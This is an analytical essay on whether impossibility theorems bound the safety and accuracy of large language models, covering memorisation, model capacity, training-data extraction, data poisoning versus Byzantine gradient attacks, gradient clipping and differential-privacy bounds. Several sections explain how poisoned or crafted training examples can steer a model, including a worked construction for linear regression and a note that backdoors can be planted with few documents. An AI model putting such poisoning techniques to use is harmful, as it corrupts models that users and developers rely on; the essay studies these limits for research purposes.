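# Whether theoretical impossibility results bound the safety and accuracy of large language models

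## Whether accuracy requires memorising the training data

Some researchers have concluded from mathematical theorems that a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and write more of it, cannot be both safe and highly accurate. This impossibility claim has three readings. The weak reading is that no method can guarantee safety at arbitrarily high accuracy, the middle reading is that securing a model greatly reduces its accuracy, and the strong reading is that safe and highly accurate models cannot exist.

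The main argument for the claim concerns the people who write the training data. They differ from one another, and some of them are fake accounts, so a model that learns enough from them to be accurate supposedly cannot also protect their privacy and resist manipulation. The argument begins with the claim that large models perform best when they fully interpolate their training data, meaning that they fit every item exactly, including rare and noisy ones. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) make this claim in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. If they are right, an accurate model must retain much of what its contributors wrote, including private details and deliberate falsehoods, and must also be very large. The later steps of the argument rely on lower bounds, meaning proven minimum errors, that grow with the model's dimension, d, which is its number of adjustable parameters.

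The claim that accuracy requires memorising the training data rests partly on experiments in which networks that fit their training data perfectly also did best on new data, and partly on theorems under which accuracy requires memorisation. Most of this work concerns classifiers, programs that sort items such as photographs into labelled classes. A model trained on trillions of words is rather different, so whether the claim holds for language models depends on how well these results carry over to them.

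### Two meanings of interpolation

"Interpolation" also has a geometric meaning, which is easy to confuse with exact fitting. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation when the new item lies within the convex hull of the training data, meaning that it is a weighted average of training items. If each item is a single number, the hull is the interval between the smallest and the largest, and most new items fall inside it. Each additional measurement per item gives a new item another way to fall outside. Above about 100 dimensions, they argue, new items almost never fall inside, so networks that predict well must be extrapolating. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that although images have very many measurements, they often lie on a structure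 of far fewer dimensions, where this argument may not hold.

The outcome of the dispute over geometry does not affect the premise of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, because a curve can pass through every training point whether or not a new point falls between them.

Exact fitting used to be considered a fault. In the textbook account, as a model grows towards the size at which it can just fit its training data, its error on new data first falls and then rises, because the model starts to reproduce noise. Around 2019 several groups showed that the error falls again as the model grows well past that size, a pattern called double descent. This shows that an exact fit can be harmless, but not that a model needs one. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that for the problems in this literature, some methods that fit less closely have guarantees at least as good.

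In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) traced the same curve by keeping a language model's size fixed and enlarging its training set. Error on new text rose as the information in the training set approached what the model could store, then fell rapidly once the data exceeded it. They tentatively suggest that a model with no room left for individual items has to share information between them, and that this shared information carries over to new text. Low error therefore occurs on both sides of the peak, when the model is large enough to fit everything and when there is far too much data to fit, but only the first case matches the premise.

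### Feldman's argument from rare cases

Feldman argues that memorisation can be necessary. He models the data as a mixture of many subgroups, each with one correct label. A subgroup might be photographs of one species of bird from one angle. The learning algorithm is not given the frequency of each subgroup in advance, and it cannot infer the labels of many subgroups from the others. In a training set of n examples, some subgroups appear many times and others exactly once. Feldman calls an example a singleton if it is the only one from its subgroup.

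Suppose the algorithm has one example from a subgroup. If that subgroup makes up about 1/n of all cases, remembering the example's label corrects the prediction on about one future case in n. If the subgroup is far rarer, remembering the label gains almost nothing. The algorithm can't tell from a single example which kind of subgroup it has seen, so it can keep the useful labels only by keeping the useless ones too.

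The theorem turns this into a minimum for the error of any algorithm A:

error(A) ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that A gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

α is the frequency of a subgroup, E is the average over the possible frequencies, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup seen exactly once. "Best achievable" refers to the best algorithm given the same n examples. Even that algorithm is often far from perfect, because nothing can help it with subgroups that never appeared in those examples.

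In one of Feldman's mixtures, scaled to 1,000 training examples and two possible labels, half of all cases come from 500 subgroups with a frequency of one in 1,000 each. The other half come from 500,000 subgroups with a frequency of one in a million each. About 184 of the more common subgroups will appear exactly once in the training set, as will about 500 of the rare ones, which makes 684 singletons. The 184 account for 18.4% of future cases and the 500 for 0.05%, so τ₁ is about 0.00027. An algorithm that ignores all the singletons and guesses at random on their subgroups loses about 9 percentage points of accuracy. If it knew the true frequencies, it could ignore the 500 with almost no loss, but nothing in the training set distinguishes them from the 184.

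Feldman's main illustration uses the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one that the algorithm fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the error, where n is the number of examples. For ten equally common classes, the total is about 7 percentage points of extra error, on top of a best achievable error of about 15%. The result depends on the shape of the tail. If subgroups are either common or extremely rare, with none near a frequency of 1/n, ignoring the singletons adds almost no error.

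When some training labels are wrong, the theorem supports less than El-Mhamdi and colleagues take from it. Fitting a singleton that may be mislabelled is still the best policy as long as its given label is more likely to be right than any other. In a well-populated subgroup, however, a wrong label can be detected from neighbouring examples, and Feldman notes that memorising it is unnecessary and can do harm. On noisy data, the best algorithm therefore memorises many rare items but deliberately misfits some common ones, so it does not fully interpolate the training data.

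His definition of memorisation is also narrower than the everyday word:

mem(i) = P(correct label on item i after training with i) − P(the same after training without i)

A value near 1 means that the model gets the item right only because the item was in its training set. The average of this value over a training set is, in expectation, almost exactly equal to the gap between accuracy on the training items and accuracy on new ones. This gap was wide for the image classifiers that prompted the theory, which had accuracy of 95 to 100% on training images and often 50 to 80% on new ones. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later looked for memorised labels in standard image collections and removed those items from the training set, and accuracy dropped significantly. They also found pairs of odd-looking images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image harmed the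 prediction on the test image but left other predictions largely unaffected.

How much accuracy is at stake depends on how much data there is per subgroup. Feldman works out the cost of capping memorisation at one half for every item, with ten classes and Zipf frequencies:

| Subgroups | Training examples | Best achievable error | Extra error under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
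| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

With five times as much data on the same problem, a model that does not memorise loses less than half as much accuracy. But if there are at least as many subgroups as training examples, the loss persists as the data grows, because more data brings in new rare subgroups. This may well be true of natural language. The same figures explain why limits on memorisation (such as differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data barely changes the outcome) affect small groups most. In a training set that mixes the first two problems in the table, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger.

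### Storing details that do not matter

Feldman's theorem is about memorising labels, but a language model that reproduces somebody's address has stored more than a label. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) constructs tasks in which every sufficiently accurate algorithm must store nearly everything about many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

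In one of these tasks, each item is a string of b bits, and each class fixes the bits at a small number of positions and leaves the rest random. With b = 10,000, a class might fix a few hundred bits. Anyone who knew the class could list its fixed bits briefly. An algorithm with a single example of the class cannot tell which bits are fixed, so it has to store most of the string to recognise the next member.

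A second task resembles language modelling more closely. Each subgroup has its own random reference string of b bits. A training example shows the beginning of the string, cut at a random point and possibly with some bits flipped, and the job is to predict the next bit of some other beginning of the same string. Since the algorithm does not know where the next cut will come, it has to hold on to everything it saw. For the version without flipped bits, with one example from one subgroup, an algorithm whose error is within ε of the best possible must store at least

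(b + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits,

where h is the binary entropy function, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. The first factor is the average length of what the algorithm saw. With b = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 the minimum is about 430 bits out of an average of 500. When bits may be flipped, the stored material includes the errors.

Over a training set of n examples, the requirement adds up to a fixed fraction of all n × b bits. The measure counts only information that an observer who already knew the true distribution would still lack, so it excludes general knowledge. In a small experiment on synthetic data, Brown and colleagues recovered an average of more than 97% of the singletons' bits from simple trained classifiers.

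These theorems concern specially built tasks whose subgroups are independent. According to the paper, this independence is "a significant simplification for a model of natural language or images", though weaker versions of the result should hold without it. The number of subgroups is also chosen to fit the number of training examples. With N equally common subgroups and on the order of N log N examples, there would very probably be no singletons left, and a model would need to store much less.

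Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how fast the required memorisation shrinks as the number of examples grows. The basic problem is deciding whether an item belongs to a cluster, given n examples of that cluster. If the clusters follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution in b dimensions, any algorithm that beats guessing by a fair margin must store on the order of b/n bits of excess information. For the first task of Brown and colleagues, the figure is about b/2²ⁿ, ignoring logarithmic factors. In that task, with b = 10,000, an algorithm would have to store thousands of bits if given one example and about ten bits if given five. In the Gaussian case simple algorithms come close to the minimum, and Feldman and colleagues conclude that more data is the only way to store less at equal accuracy. They connect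 this with language models by observing that a language model is a classifier, which picks the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the context. Similar contexts form clusters, many of which have only a few members in the training data.

Together these results show that, on long-tailed data, near-optimal accuracy requires an algorithm to store a good deal about items it has seen once or a few times, and progressively less about items it has seen more often. This is a weaker claim than that accuracy requires memorising the training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this field, describes it as unclear whether even the weaker claim applies to more typical datasets.

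### How much a language model can hold

A more direct test for language models is to compare their storage capacity with the size of their training data. Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by compression. A language model assigns probabilities to texts, and a more probable text can be encoded in fewer bits. They use a second, reference model to represent general knowledge of the language. The amount of a text that is memorised is how many fewer bits the trained model needs to encode it than the reference model does. The answer to a calculation such as 2¹⁰⁰ would not count as memorised, because a model could work it out without having seen it.

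One experiment measured the limit on how much a model can memorise by training on data with no patterns to learn. It used small models of the GPT-2 design, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and sequences of 64 tokens, each token picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits, and a model can compress it only by memorising it. As the training set grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

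Other measurements differ, but the differences matter little here. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports published estimates of 2 to 4 bits, with the lower figure coming from experiments with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data design in 96 training runs on its own family of models and measured 0.78 bits.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is 0.0019 bits per training token, or about one bit for every 520 tokens. At 0.78 bits per parameter, it is about one bit for every 2,400 tokens. The number of bits needed for an exact fit depends on how unpredictable the text is to a reader who already knows the language well. Even at one bit per token, which is surely too low, the model could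 hold about a fifth of one per cent of its training data, and only if it held nothing else.

This conclusion hardly depends on the measured capacity. If each parameter took up 16 bits on disk and every bit served as storage, the same model would have 0.0085 bits per token, still a small fraction of what an exact fit requires. The example is not unusual. Capacity per token depends on the number of training tokens per parameter, which Morris and colleagues put at 100 or more for all contemporary language models. At exactly 100, the measured capacity comes to 0.036 bits per token. Language models of this kind are on the side of the double-descent peak where there is too much data to fit exactly.

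El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that accuracy demands ever more user-generated text, but the more text developers train a model of a given size on, the smaller the share of it the model can interpolate. They estimate that a billion people produce 10¹⁵ words in a decade. To fit that much text exactly at one bit per word, a model would need roughly 280 trillion parameters. Their remark that large models can memorise the whole of Wikipedia is more plausible. By their count the English edition has about 4 billion words, and the 8-billion-parameter model has room for about 7 bits per word. That might nearly be enough for a model that did nothing but memorise Wikipedia.

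### How much text comes back out

A model's capacity limits how much of its training data it can store. There is less evidence about how much it actually stores, and how much of that an outsider could extract.

Morris and colleagues trained further models on real web text, after removing duplicates with unusual care, and varied the size of the training set. They then gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the rest exactly. Models trained on the smallest sets always did. As the sets grew, the rate fell to nearly the same level as for passages the model had never seen, which was above zero because some continuations are easy to guess. For the largest sets, reproducing a training passage was therefore not evidence that the model had memorised it.

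A more sensitive test is to judge whether a passage was in the training data from how well the model predicts it. The test's success depends on the ratio of the model's capacity to the amount of training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a curve to this relationship on small models, then checked it on larger ones. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they chose three training set sizes at which the curve predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The observed scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. Extrapolated to the ratios of current models, the curve predicts that the test does no better than chance on an average passage. This means that the model predicts its training text hardly better than new text. In Feldman's terms, that gap equals average memorisation, which must therefore be slight.

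Findings about average passages in clean, deduplicated data may not hold for rare strings, or for models whose developers did not use such data. Nasr and colleagues, in a result that Feldman and colleagues report, estimated that an outsider could extract at least 0.852% of the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. The recoverable material included personal addresses and web links, which seem to contribute little to a model's command of language. The estimate covers a single model that is now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about systems in use today, but it does show that a deployed model of that period kept more than general patterns. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theoretical work on language models by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), also cites findings by Carlini and colleagues that memorisation is likely to increase with model size unless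 developers act against it.

### Partial memorisation, duplicates and looking things up

A defender of the impossibility argument can give up the claim of full interpolation and keep most of the rest. About 0.2 per cent of 15 trillion tokens is still some 29 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model has room for more than 800 million ten-digit telephone numbers, at about 33 bits each. A model breaches privacy if it reveals even one person's details, however small a share of the data they are. Manipulation does not require interpolation either, since a model can learn a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger) from a small number of planted documents. Feldman's reasoning explains why at least some of this dependence on single items improves accuracy, so developers could not remove it all without losing accuracy.

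This reply seems right, but it mainly supports the weak reading of the impossibility claim, on which no method can guarantee safety at arbitrarily high accuracy, because the last gains in accuracy depend on the singletons. It gives much less support to the middle reading, on which securing a model greatly reduces its accuracy. Estimating that loss would require τ₁ for natural text and the share of singletons whose content a model could not infer from the rest of the data, and none of these works supplies either. A fact stated explicitly in one document is often implied by several others, and in Feldman's model an item whose label follows from the rest does not need memorising. If a fact appears only once and nothing else implies it, a model that fails to store it must either abstain or guess, and guessing is one route to hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods.

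Feldman's count may be too low. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising a rare item can help a model with new combinations that include the item's features, as well as with the item's own subgroup. Each memorised item would then help with more cases than τ₁ accounts for, and failing to memorise it would add more error.

Removing duplicates from the training data, by contrast, can improve both safety and accuracy. Copies of the same passage are a major cause of verbatim memorisation. Gan and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained on deduplicated text reproduced less of it, became less vulnerable to privacy attacks, and performed better on new text. However, models can also piece a passage together from near-copies that differ in a few words, which a search for exact duplicates misses. More importantly, deduplication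 reduces the memorisation of repeated passages, which no theorem has shown to be necessary. The long tail of rare items remains, and Feldman's argument still applies to it.

Developers might also let a model look facts up in an external collection and keep its parameters for general skills. Brown and colleagues' result still applies to this design, because they prove it for any algorithm and define the model as everything carried over from the training data for use in prediction, which includes a collection of documents kept for consultation. If accuracy on rare cases requires the details, they must be stored in either the parameters or the collection.

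Whether facts are stored in a model's parameters or in a collection it consults affects the rest of the argument, though. An operator can delete a document from a collection, restrict who may consult it or record where it came from, but can't easily do the same with a fact spread over billions of parameters. The lower bounds that El-Mhamdi and colleagues use also grow with the number of parameters, and a collection adds none. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters, and 100 passes over the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. A model that consulted the database could do without them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would then have to rely on their other grounds for claiming that accurate models must have a very high dimension, which are the observed gains from scale and a rough comparison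 with the brain. If one per cent of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses were essential to conversation, they argue, a model would need 10¹³ parameters. They call that comparison an oversimplification, and it concerns the difficulty of conversation, not whether a model must remember its training data.

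## Whether training a language model is as hard as estimating an average

The lower bounds that make a large dimension look dangerous concern mean estimation, not language models. Mean estimation here means computing the average of many people's vectors while protecting each person's privacy or resisting people who submit false vectors. To apply these bounds to language models, El-Mhamdi and colleagues need the further claim, which they word cautiously, that training a large model securely is "unlikely to be easier" than estimating an average securely.

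### From averages to training

One reason they give is the way developers train models. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, each guided by a gradient, a vector describing how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The gradient for the whole training set is the average of the gradients for each contributor's data. Training therefore repeatedly averages contributors' gradients, and anyone who can corrupt the averages can steer the model.

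This describes current practice and doesn't rule out some other method. The paper's more general argument uses least squares, the problem of minimising squared distances. Suppose each contributor n holds a vector xₙ, and the error of a parameter vector θ for that contributor is ‖θ − xₙ‖², the squared distance between the two. The θ with the smallest total error is the average of the xₙ. If three contributors hold the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the total error is (θ − 2)² + (θ − 4)² + (θ − 9)², which is smallest at θ = 5. A secure method for every learning problem would therefore also compute averages securely. So if no method can estimate averages securely beyond a certain accuracy, no method can solve every learning problem securely beyond a corresponding accuracy.

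*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) proves a precise version for participants who may send anything. The learner must work for any honest participants' error functions that meet four mild conditions, such as having gradients that do not change abruptly. It has quality C if it stops where the gradient of the average honest error has length at most about C × K, where K is the largest difference between two honest participants' gradients at the same parameters. In the least-squares problem each gradient is 2(θ − xₙ), so K is twice the largest distance between two honest vectors, and the gradient of the average error is twice the distance from θ to the honest average. The factors of two cancel, so the learner has estimated the average to within about C times the largest distance between two honest vectors.

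They also prove the converse, that a robust method of averaging yields an equally robust learner, even for neural networks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite no such equivalence for privacy and treat the hardness of private averaging as evidence that private learning is hard. The least-squares argument still applies, because a learner that is private on every problem is private on least squares.

### Fabricated text and manipulated gradients

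The bounds on robust averaging assume that a dishonest participant can submit any vector. People who post on the web supply only text, from which the developer computes gradient vectors. If text can produce only some gradients, the bounds may overstate what a poisoner (someone who plants fabricated training data) can do.

This restriction has no effect for the simplest models. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows this for linear regression, which predicts a number y from an input vector x as the product α·x, where α holds the parameters. The gradient on one example is (α·x − y)x. An attacker who wants the gradient g can submit the input x = g with the label y = α·g − 1, which makes the bracket equal 1 and the gradient equal g. If training uses a plain average, one such example can make any α the attacker chooses the best fit to the whole training set.

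Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) extend this to whole training runs in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. ("Byzantine" describes participants who may behave arbitrarily.) In their setting, each user has a personal model, all users share a common one, and training pulls the personal and common models towards each other. A gradient attacker sends false gradients during training and can react to what happens, while a poisoner can only choose a dataset beforehand. The paper proves that if a gradient attack can bring the common model to some target, a poisoner can bring it as close to that target as desired. In the proof, the poisoner finds a personal model that would pull on the common model just as the gradient the attack settles on does, then labels enough data with that personal model for training to learn it.

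The theorem assumes that the error functions are convex, or bowl-shaped, so that any minimum is the best one. It also assumes a constant step size, an attack whose gradients converge, and a system in which any user who supplies enough honest data recovers their preferred model. Deep networks generally don't meet the condition that Farhadkhani and colleagues use to establish this last property. They suggest that the theory still applies when only a network's last layer is trained, if the attacker can construct inputs with the required internal representation, and they report a successful attack of this kind on an image classifier. Pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large body of text, is very different because it adjusts all the layers.

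Even for convex problems, the equivalence may not survive a defence. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that the 2022 result covers only training by plain averaging. They study a robust rule that keeps the most mutually consistent gradients and discards the rest. If at least a third of the participants are dishonest, gradient attacks can increase the gap between training error and error on new data by strictly more than any poisoning can. With f dishonest participants out of n, the ratio is at least of the order of

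(n − f) / √(f(n − 2f)),

which is 2 when f is a third of n and exceeds √n/2 as f approaches a half. The reason is that poisoners must commit to their data in advance, and their gradients still have to come from the model's error function. A gradient attacker can change tactics on noticing a single altered example. In a numerical test with 15 participants, the gap appeared for every number of dishonest participants from one to seven. Below a third, however, Boudou and colleagues could not establish whether it is more than a constant factor. A bound proved against arbitrary gradients may therefore be too pessimistic about people who can only write text.

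### Every learning problem, or just one

The least-squares argument shows that no method is secure on every learning problem, but some method might still be secure on language modelling. The bounds rely on hard cases in which the contributors' vectors are placed wherever they do the most damage, whereas people who write English agree on most of its grammar and spelling and on many facts. If all honest data come from the same distribution, the learner in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* can make the final gradient as small as desired despite the dishonest participants. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning from such uniform data can be secure, and base their argument on the differences between language users.

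Training constantly uses averages, but it tolerates inaccurate ones, so this use also does not settle whether training is as hard as estimating an average. The 2020 method relies on that tolerance. It estimates gradients from small, noisy samples at first, when the true gradient is typically long and a rough direction is good enough, and from larger samples later, when the gradient is shorter and errors do more harm.

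A better reply is that language modelling itself contains an averaging problem. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that people would complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time with different names. Suppose 1,000 people each complete it once and 400 write "Roger Federer". The prediction that minimises the usual training error gives that name a probability of 0.4. The full set of predicted probabilities is the average of 1,000 vectors, each with a 1 for the name one person chose and a 0 for every other name. A method that learns to predict such text accurately and securely must therefore estimate this average securely.

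This answers the objection, but the resulting averaging problem is fairly easy. Its vectors have one entry for each possible continuation rather than each parameter, and their length is 1 however large the model is. If ten of the 1,000 people are fake accounts, they can move a plain average by at most one percentage point. Fake accounts can shift the average much more for a sentence that only three genuine people ever complete. A lower bound for language modelling as a whole would have to combine a vast number of contexts like these, with each contributor supplying text for only a few of them.

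### Parameter error and behavioural error

Bounds on estimating an average apply to the distance between the estimated vector and the true one. For a model, the equivalent is parameter error, the distance between the parameters that training produced and the ideal ones. Users notice only behavioural error, the loss of accuracy or safety in what the model does.

A large error in a model's parameters can leave its output unchanged, and the exact average of two good models' parameters can produce a bad model. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and multiplies its input by a × b. The settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) are more than 4 units apart, yet both multiply the input by 4. Their average, (2.5, 2.5), multiplies it by 6.25. Neural networks have the same property on a larger scale, because swapping two neurons together with their connections changes the parameters but not the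 function. Farhadkhani and colleagues give this as the reason why a user's "preferred model" is ill-defined for deep networks.

Near a minimum, the extra training error is approximately

½ × (c₁e₁² + c₂e₂² + …),

where eᵢ is the parameter error in direction i and cᵢ is the curvature of the error function in that direction. Suppose a model has a million parameters and is off by 0.01 in every direction, a total distance of 10. If every curvature is 1, the extra error is 50. If only 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest are flat, it is 0.05. The number of parameters alone therefore says little about the damage.

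The best reply is a lower bound stated directly in terms of training error. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, prove that when f of n participants have poisoned data, the extra error of any method in a broad class is, in the worst case, at least of the order of

(f/n) × (ζ²/μ).

ζ² is the average squared distance between honest participants' gradients and their mean, and μ measures how quickly the gradient grows as the error rises above its minimum. This result needs no equivalence with gradient attacks, since it concerns poisoned data from the start. A robust method achieves the same order of error, even against arbitrary gradients, if the error function is about equally curved in all directions.

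So poisoning can reduce accuracy as well as shift the parameters. But the hard case in the proof has a single parameter and a quadratic error function, for which the extra error is a constant times the squared parameter error. The proof does not show that language modelling contains a comparable case. The theorem also assumes that the honest error is at its minimum wherever the gradient is zero, which is a demanding condition for a large network. The dimension d does not appear in the bound. If ζ and μ stay fixed, halving the share of poisoned participants halves the minimum extra error, and adding parameters has no effect.

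### The radius and the choice of scale

The dimension d enters the argument of El-Mhamdi and colleagues partly through the radius Δ, the largest length that a single contributor's vector may have. Their lower bounds on squared error, for privacy and for poisoning, are both proportional to Δ². They expect Δ to grow as √d but don't prove it. This is plausible because a vector with d entries, each with a typical size of 1, has a length of √d. For a model with a trillion parameters, Δ would then be a million.

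However, a designer can fix Δ by clipping, which shortens every vector longer than Δ to length Δ without changing its direction. With Δ = 1, clipping multiplies a gradient of length 50 by 0.02.

Suppose that in the trillion-parameter model, where Δ is a million, the estimated average is off by a distance of 10,000, or 1% of Δ. If the designer divides every vector by a million, Δ becomes 1 and the error becomes 0.01. Training multiplies the average by a step size that the designer also chooses, so a step size a million times larger cancels the division and leaves every update unchanged. The absolute size of the error therefore depends on the choice of units. Dividing both bounds by Δ² removes one of the two factors of d from the privacy bound and makes the poisoning bound independent of d.

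Limiting the length of gradients can stop an attack that would otherwise succeed. In an experiment by Farhadkhani and colleagues, an attacker tried to make a shared classifier of handwritten digits label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Ten honest users each held 6,000 images. The attack succeeded when the pull between personal and common models grew with the distance between them, but failed under a rule that capped each user's gradient at a fixed length.

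Defenders of the impossibility argument can reply in two ways. First, clipping distorts the average. The numbers 1, 1 and 10 have an average of 4, but clipping them at 2 reduces it to about 1.3. An estimate whose error is small relative to Δ may therefore be close to the clipped average but far from the true one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that gradient lengths for language data follow a power law, with a few very long gradients, and they attribute this to the rarity of most sentence completions. If unusual text produces the longest gradients, clipping at a low Δ suppresses information from the rare items that Feldman's argument for memorisation depends on.

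The other reply is that an error can be small relative to Δ and still be larger than the honest average. If Δ = 1 and the error is 0.01, the error is 2% of an honest average of length 0.5 but ten times an honest average of length 0.001. Hoang proves that clipping can fail this way at any Δ in linear and logistic regression when honest inputs point evenly in all directions and the dimension is high enough, because the honest gradients then nearly cancel. The number to measure in a real training run is therefore the error divided by the length of the honest average. Changing units does not improve that ratio, and neither d nor Δ alone determines it.

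### What a reduction to language modelling would have to show

The least-squares step supports the weak reading of the impossibility claim for methods that must work on every learning problem. To establish it for language models, a proof would have to turn averaging problems into collections of text that people could plausibly write. Each contributor's vector would have to correspond to that contributor's documents, so that removing one person or adding one fake account was the same change in both problems. A model that predicted the text well would have to reveal the average through its outputs, and an error in the average would have to appear as worse predictions or unsafe behaviour. The proof would also have to work for an attacker who could use only text written in advance.

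The tennis example meets these conditions, but its dimension is no larger than the number of possible continuations. The middle reading, that security greatly reduces accuracy, holds only if the minimum error is large relative to the honest signal, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument requires that minimum to grow with the model. But the number of parameters, d, doesn't measure the difficulty of the task. A developer could double d by adding parameters that never affect the output, and the text would be no harder to learn securely. A sound lower bound would have to replace d with the number of independent quantities that a model must estimate from its contributors to predict their text well.

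## Whether privacy guarantees rule out accuracy

The number of parameters, d, matters most in the privacy part of the impossibility argument. El-Mhamdi and colleagues take a proven minimum for the error of any private average, insert a value of d in the trillions, and conclude that a large model cannot be both accurate and private. The theorem is sound, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as a large error and on what exactly the guarantee protects.

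### The definition

Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set X of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ X] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ X] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The probabilities come from random choices that the method makes during training.

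Suppose D contains the emails of a billion people and D′ leaves out Anna's. A developer trains a model on one of them, and someone asks it what illness Anna has. If the model trained without her emails would name the right illness in 1 attempt out of 1,000, the model trained with them can do so in at most 2.7 out of 1,000 when ε = 1, and 7.4 when ε = 2. When ε = 7, the limit is above 1,000 out of 1,000, so the guarantee excludes nothing in this case. δ is an allowance for rare failures. A method that published each person's emails with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

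This definition conflicts with the kind of memorisation that Feldman showed to be useful. Under differential privacy, his measure of memorisation is at most (e^ε − 1)p + δ for any item, where p is the probability of getting the item right without having seen it. With p = 0.001 and ε = 2, the limit is about 0.006. Seeing a hard-to-guess fact once therefore makes a private model almost no more likely to get it right, and Feldman's theorem shows that missing such facts lowers accuracy. This supports the weak reading of the impossibility claim and does not depend on averages of vectors or the size of the model.

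### The lower bound on private averages

El-Mhamdi and colleagues take a different route. Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*, proved minimum errors for private averages, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt one of them to vectors that lie in a ball. For every private method there is some input on which the mean squared error is at least of the order of

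σ(ε, δ) × d × Δ² / (N² (log 2d)⁴).

Here N is the number of people, d is the number of entries in each person's vector, and Δ is again the radius. The factor σ(ε, δ) grows as the guarantee becomes stricter. Kattis and Nikolov give it as

σ(ε, δ) = (½√ε + √(2 log(1/δ))) / ε,

which is about 3.7 for ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and about 69 for ε = 0.1 and the same δ. In their version the error itself is proportional to σ, so the squared error is proportional to σ².

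The logarithm comes from a proof that covers sets of many shapes. With d = 10¹², (log 2d)⁴ is about 640,000, which would greatly weaken the bound. For a ball, however, Kattis and Nikolov show that the bound holds without the logarithm. They also show that the simple method of computing the true average and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σΔ/N to each entry comes within a constant factor of the minimum error. The mean squared error of this method is σ²dΔ²/N².

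The proof starts from an earlier result about questionnaires, which also make it easier to see why d matters. Suppose N people answer d yes/no questions, coded +1 and −1, and a statistician publishes the average answer to each question. Someone who knows all of Anna's answers can multiply each published average by her answer and add up the products. Anna's participation moves every average by 1/N towards her answer, so it raises this total by d/N. If each published average contains an independent error of typical size e, the errors make the total fluctuate by only about √d × e. Hiding whether Anna took part requires √d × e to be at least about d/N, so e must be at least about √d/N. Summed over d questions, the squared error is then d²/N². A list of d answers has length √d, so Δ² = d, and the result agrees with the bound.

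The more questions people answer, the easier it becomes to recognise any one person in the averages. The statistician can prevent this only by making each average less precise. The proof has to cover every private method, including those more sophisticated than adding independent errors. Kattis and Nikolov extend the result from questionnaires to balls by observing that the possible lists of answers form the corners of a cube that fits inside a ball, so a method that works for the ball must also work for the cube.

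### From d to √d

With a trillion parameters and a billion people, the bound is 10¹² × Δ² / 10¹⁸, or Δ²/10⁶, leaving out σ and the logarithm. If Δ² = d, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect, the squared error is about a million. They write the bound as d²/N² and conclude that accuracy requires d to be far smaller than N. No dataset has trillions of contributors, so on this view a model of that size can't be both private and accurate.

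A squared error of a million is small relative to the vectors in this example, whose squared length can be as large as Δ² = d, or a trillion. The squared error is one millionth of Δ², so the distance between the estimate and the true average is one thousandth of Δ. In the questionnaire, each published average would be off by about 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. In general, the squared error d²/N² divided by Δ² is d/N², which is small whenever N is far larger than √d. For a trillion parameters, N must be far more than a million people, while the original requirement was far more than a trillion.

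The minimum error also cannot grow without limit as d increases. Kattis and Nikolov point out that a method can ignore the data and always answer zero, which is perfectly private and has an error of at most Δ.

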